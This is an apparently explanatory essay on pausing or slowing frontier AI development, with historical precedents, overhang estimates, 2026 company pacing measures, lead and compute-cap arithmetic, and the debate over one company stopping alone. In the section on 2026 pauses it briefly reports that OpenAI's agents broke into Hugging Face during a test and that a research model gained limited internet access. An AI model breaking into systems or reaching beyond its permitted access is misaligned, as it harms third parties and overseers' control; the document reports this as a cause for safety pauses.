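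Whether people want to restart a halted technology depends partly on what it means to them. Ritchie thinks stigma comes closest to making a halt permanent, as with slavery or chemical warfare, which a country like Britain would find very hard to make respectable again. New institutions also help a halt last. Ending nuclear tests required a monitoring system, an international organisation and programmes for maintaining warheads without explosions. The maintenance programmes gave the weapons laboratories another way to do their job, which must have made the halt easier for them to accept.

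Ritchie's American example shows that a decline can also reverse. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and the armed forces offered fewer careers working with them. Critics called this decline "structural disarmament". The government then acted to rebuild the skills, because it still wanted the weapons.

By these standards, a pause in AI training would be a weak decline. The chips, code and weights of existing models would survive, and engineers would keep practising on products or safety research. Ritchie would extend the strictest form of disarmament to civil nuclear power, because a country with nuclear power can rearm more easily. The AI equivalent would be restricting ordinary data centres, which would cost far more than pausing training.

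### Technologies that nobody built

Moratoria are only one form of restraint. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned although many at the time thought them inevitable. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. The Soviet Union cancelled an early form of the internet.

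Many of these ideas were arguably unattractive anyway. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were dangerous and expensive. The absence of a technology that nobody would have built doesn't show how well restraint works. Maas agrees that some technologies looked unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that motives are hard to separate. He attributes other decisions to political infighting or diplomacy, and a few to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He also thinks the list is too short, because abandoned projects leave few records and later observers assume that they would never have worked.

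Nuclear weapons programmes are his best answer to the objection. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 such programmes and abandoned most of them. The weapons worked, and other countries wanted them enough to pay for them. However, this is evidence that particular governments can hold back, often under pressure from allies. Other countries had the capability throughout.

Maas doubts that AI would be as easy to restrain. Several of the abandoned technologies would have taken a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing useful to sell along the way, and a single institution often controlled the work. AI developers earn money from each model, and several companies and countries can build one.

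### Does progress catch up afterwards?

A pause gains less if people catch up as soon as it ends. In AI this worry is called hardware overhang. Chips keep improving while training stops, so developers can train much bigger models as soon as they restart. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents in several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies. A precedent had to show a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend.

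The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved from 1939 to 1963 because the Second World War diverted industry and jet engines were at first reserved for the military. Jet-powered cars then raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but a technical obstacle caused their pause, rather than a ban or a war.

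AI Impacts suggests several reasons why a field may not catch up to its earlier trend after a pause. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and rules on recombinant DNA are still stricter than before 1974. Investors and skilled people leave a field that might face another ban. A pause in AI may also slow progress in advanced chips, since AI developers are among the biggest buyers. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would bring reactor costs back to 1960s levels, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have led by now.

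The finding is weaker than several hundred graphs would suggest, because most of the technologies never had a pause with an outside cause. The graphs therefore can't show how often growth catches up after such a pause. The search would also have missed the Soviet tests of 1961, which look very much like catch-up.

The amount of catch-up should depend on which work continues. Suppose a two-year pause stops large training runs only. If chips improve by 40% a year and better methods cut the computing power needed threefold a year, a developer with the same budget comes back with

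1.4² × 3² ≈ 18

times as much effective computing power. If research on methods stops as well, the factor is about two. The research matters much more than the chips.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long halt to AI is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Past moratoria support her view. The halts that lasted for decades were in cloning, which few people wanted, and nuclear testing, for which the laboratories had found a substitute. Gene research resumed within months. Some people still fear that AI would never catch up after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on a wave of investment, which a pause would break, leaving only the slow improvement of chips.

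### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause.

OpenAI then slowed down twice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company slowed development in August because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test, and because it had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It stopped some training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The second pause ran for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a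 research model had gained limited access to the internet. It brought a modest but definite gain. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that researchers can learn from current models, and that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies first, then limits agreed among democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with China.

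The more specific November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and capability thresholds that a developer may cross only with matching safeguards. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

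Anthropic has adopted a shorter version alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research, and it has delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. The company calls these steps experiments and has not made them permanent.

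Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed rules for it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the steps are far too small, since 14 days for each generation of models would total only 84 days if the sixth from now is one that nobody can control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law, including leaving states free to go further, but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate.

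### How much of a lead a pause uses up

If a developer with a four-month lead pauses alone for 60 to 90 days, it uses up half to three quarters of that lead. Anthropic's six-week training delay would use up about a third.

The measured lead may be a poor guide to how long a developer can pause before a rival overtakes it. The lead is normally measured as the time since the leader was at the rival's current level, but a developer that has stopped needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's level. Suppose the leader was improving by 12 points a year and is 4 points ahead when it stops, which makes a four-month lead. A rival that improves by 8 points a year will catch up in six months, and one that improves by 16 points a year will catch up in three.

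If rivals learn from the leader's outputs and ideas, they should slow down once it stops releasing anything new, so the leader could lose less ground by pausing than the size of its lead suggests. But a rival may already have a stronger model that it has not released, in which case the leader would lose more.

The size of the lead also depends on the rival. The lead over the best downloadable models is roughly four months, but the closest competitor is usually another closed developer. OpenAI was only about three weeks behind Claude Mythos Preview in April. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety when it matters most. If that is right, a 60-day pause would last more than twice as long as the lead.

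A waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes is milder than a full stop, because researchers can carry on with their older models. If the new model would make their research s times as fast, a wait of W days sets them back by only

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.5, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets the developer back 20 to 30 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait causes a delay of less than five days, and Häggström's 84-day wait causes one of 28. The same formula applies to the benefit, so the rule burdens the developer little largely because it does not slow progress much. It would matter more with a model that made research three times as fast, since a 90-day wait would then cause a 60-day delay.

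How much of a lead a pause uses up depends less on its length than on who else has to stop. If a pause binds everyone, nobody loses their lead, and the world gains the full length of the pause. If it binds only American companies, it uses up their lead over China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A full stop of 60 to 90 days would use between a sixth and a half of that, and a larger share if China is closer.

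### Capping the computing power

A government could also limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap loses its effect over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor g each year, an ability that now needs k times the cap comes within reach after

t = ln k / ln g years

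If an ability needs ten times the cap (k = 10) and that requirement falls threefold each year (g = 3), t is about 2.1 years.

The estimate that compute requirements halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023 implies a g of about 2.8, but its range of 5 to 14 months puts g anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. Karpathy's GPT-2 runs and the nanochat records that followed imply a g of about five since 2024, but that is probably too high for large models, because small ones are easier to tinker with.

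| g per year | Basis | Years until reach, k = 10 | Years until reach, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Assumed effect of a research halt | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 1.8 | Low end of the range | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | Close to the central estimate | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | High end of the range, and nanochat | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 | Halving every four months | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Stopping research would almost certainly lower g, but nobody has measured by how much. A rule that covered experiments as well as large training runs would slow the discovery of better methods. The cap itself might also lower g. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past gain came from methods that help mainly in very large models, which developers under a cap could not build.

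But g would probably stay well above 1. Developers could still apply ideas that others have already published, and some research needs as little equipment as the AI agent's work on nanochat did, so a government could hardly find everyone doing it. Amodei's waiting period is in effect another way to lower g, because it temporarily keeps the strongest models out of the search for better methods.

A government could instead lower the cap each year to keep pace. A cap that started at 10²⁶ operations and fell threefold a year would be about 4 × 10²³ after five years, not much more than GPT-3 needed in 2020. By then the rule would cover many more companies and university laboratories, which would make it harder to enforce.

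### Should one company stop alone?

In autumn 2026 this became a dispute about "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term to argue against the strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his position in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely. Without one, he thinks the best hope is that careful companies stay in front and use their lead to work on safety, which they cannot do if they have already stopped.

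Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, similarly argues that if the leaders stop, the trailing companies catch up, and a close race pushes everyone to take more risks. The post carried an advertisement from the AI company Mechanize, though Decker says the sponsorship did not affect the views in it. The argument depends on the leaders using their lead, and a lead of under a month would give them little to use.

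In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Alexander's plan amounts to much the same thing as openly racing for dominance. In both, a group that trusts itself speeds up to be ahead of people it trusts less. Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could backfire if no global pause follows, but expects moderate ones would probably help.

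OpenAI has proposed avoiding the choice by having developers agree on capability limits and requiring them to show that their safeguards work before they pass each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not decided where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass it.

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can be the first to pause without pausing forever. It would halt its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed, which limits the harm if pausing was a mistake. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies are not used to making such judgments.

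The Soviet Union twice stopped nuclear testing on its own and waited for the United States to follow. The first time, the United States did not, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 18 months. The second time, the United States followed after a year. An AI developer that paused with a four-month lead would have to decide much sooner whether to resume, unless it was willing to lose that lead.
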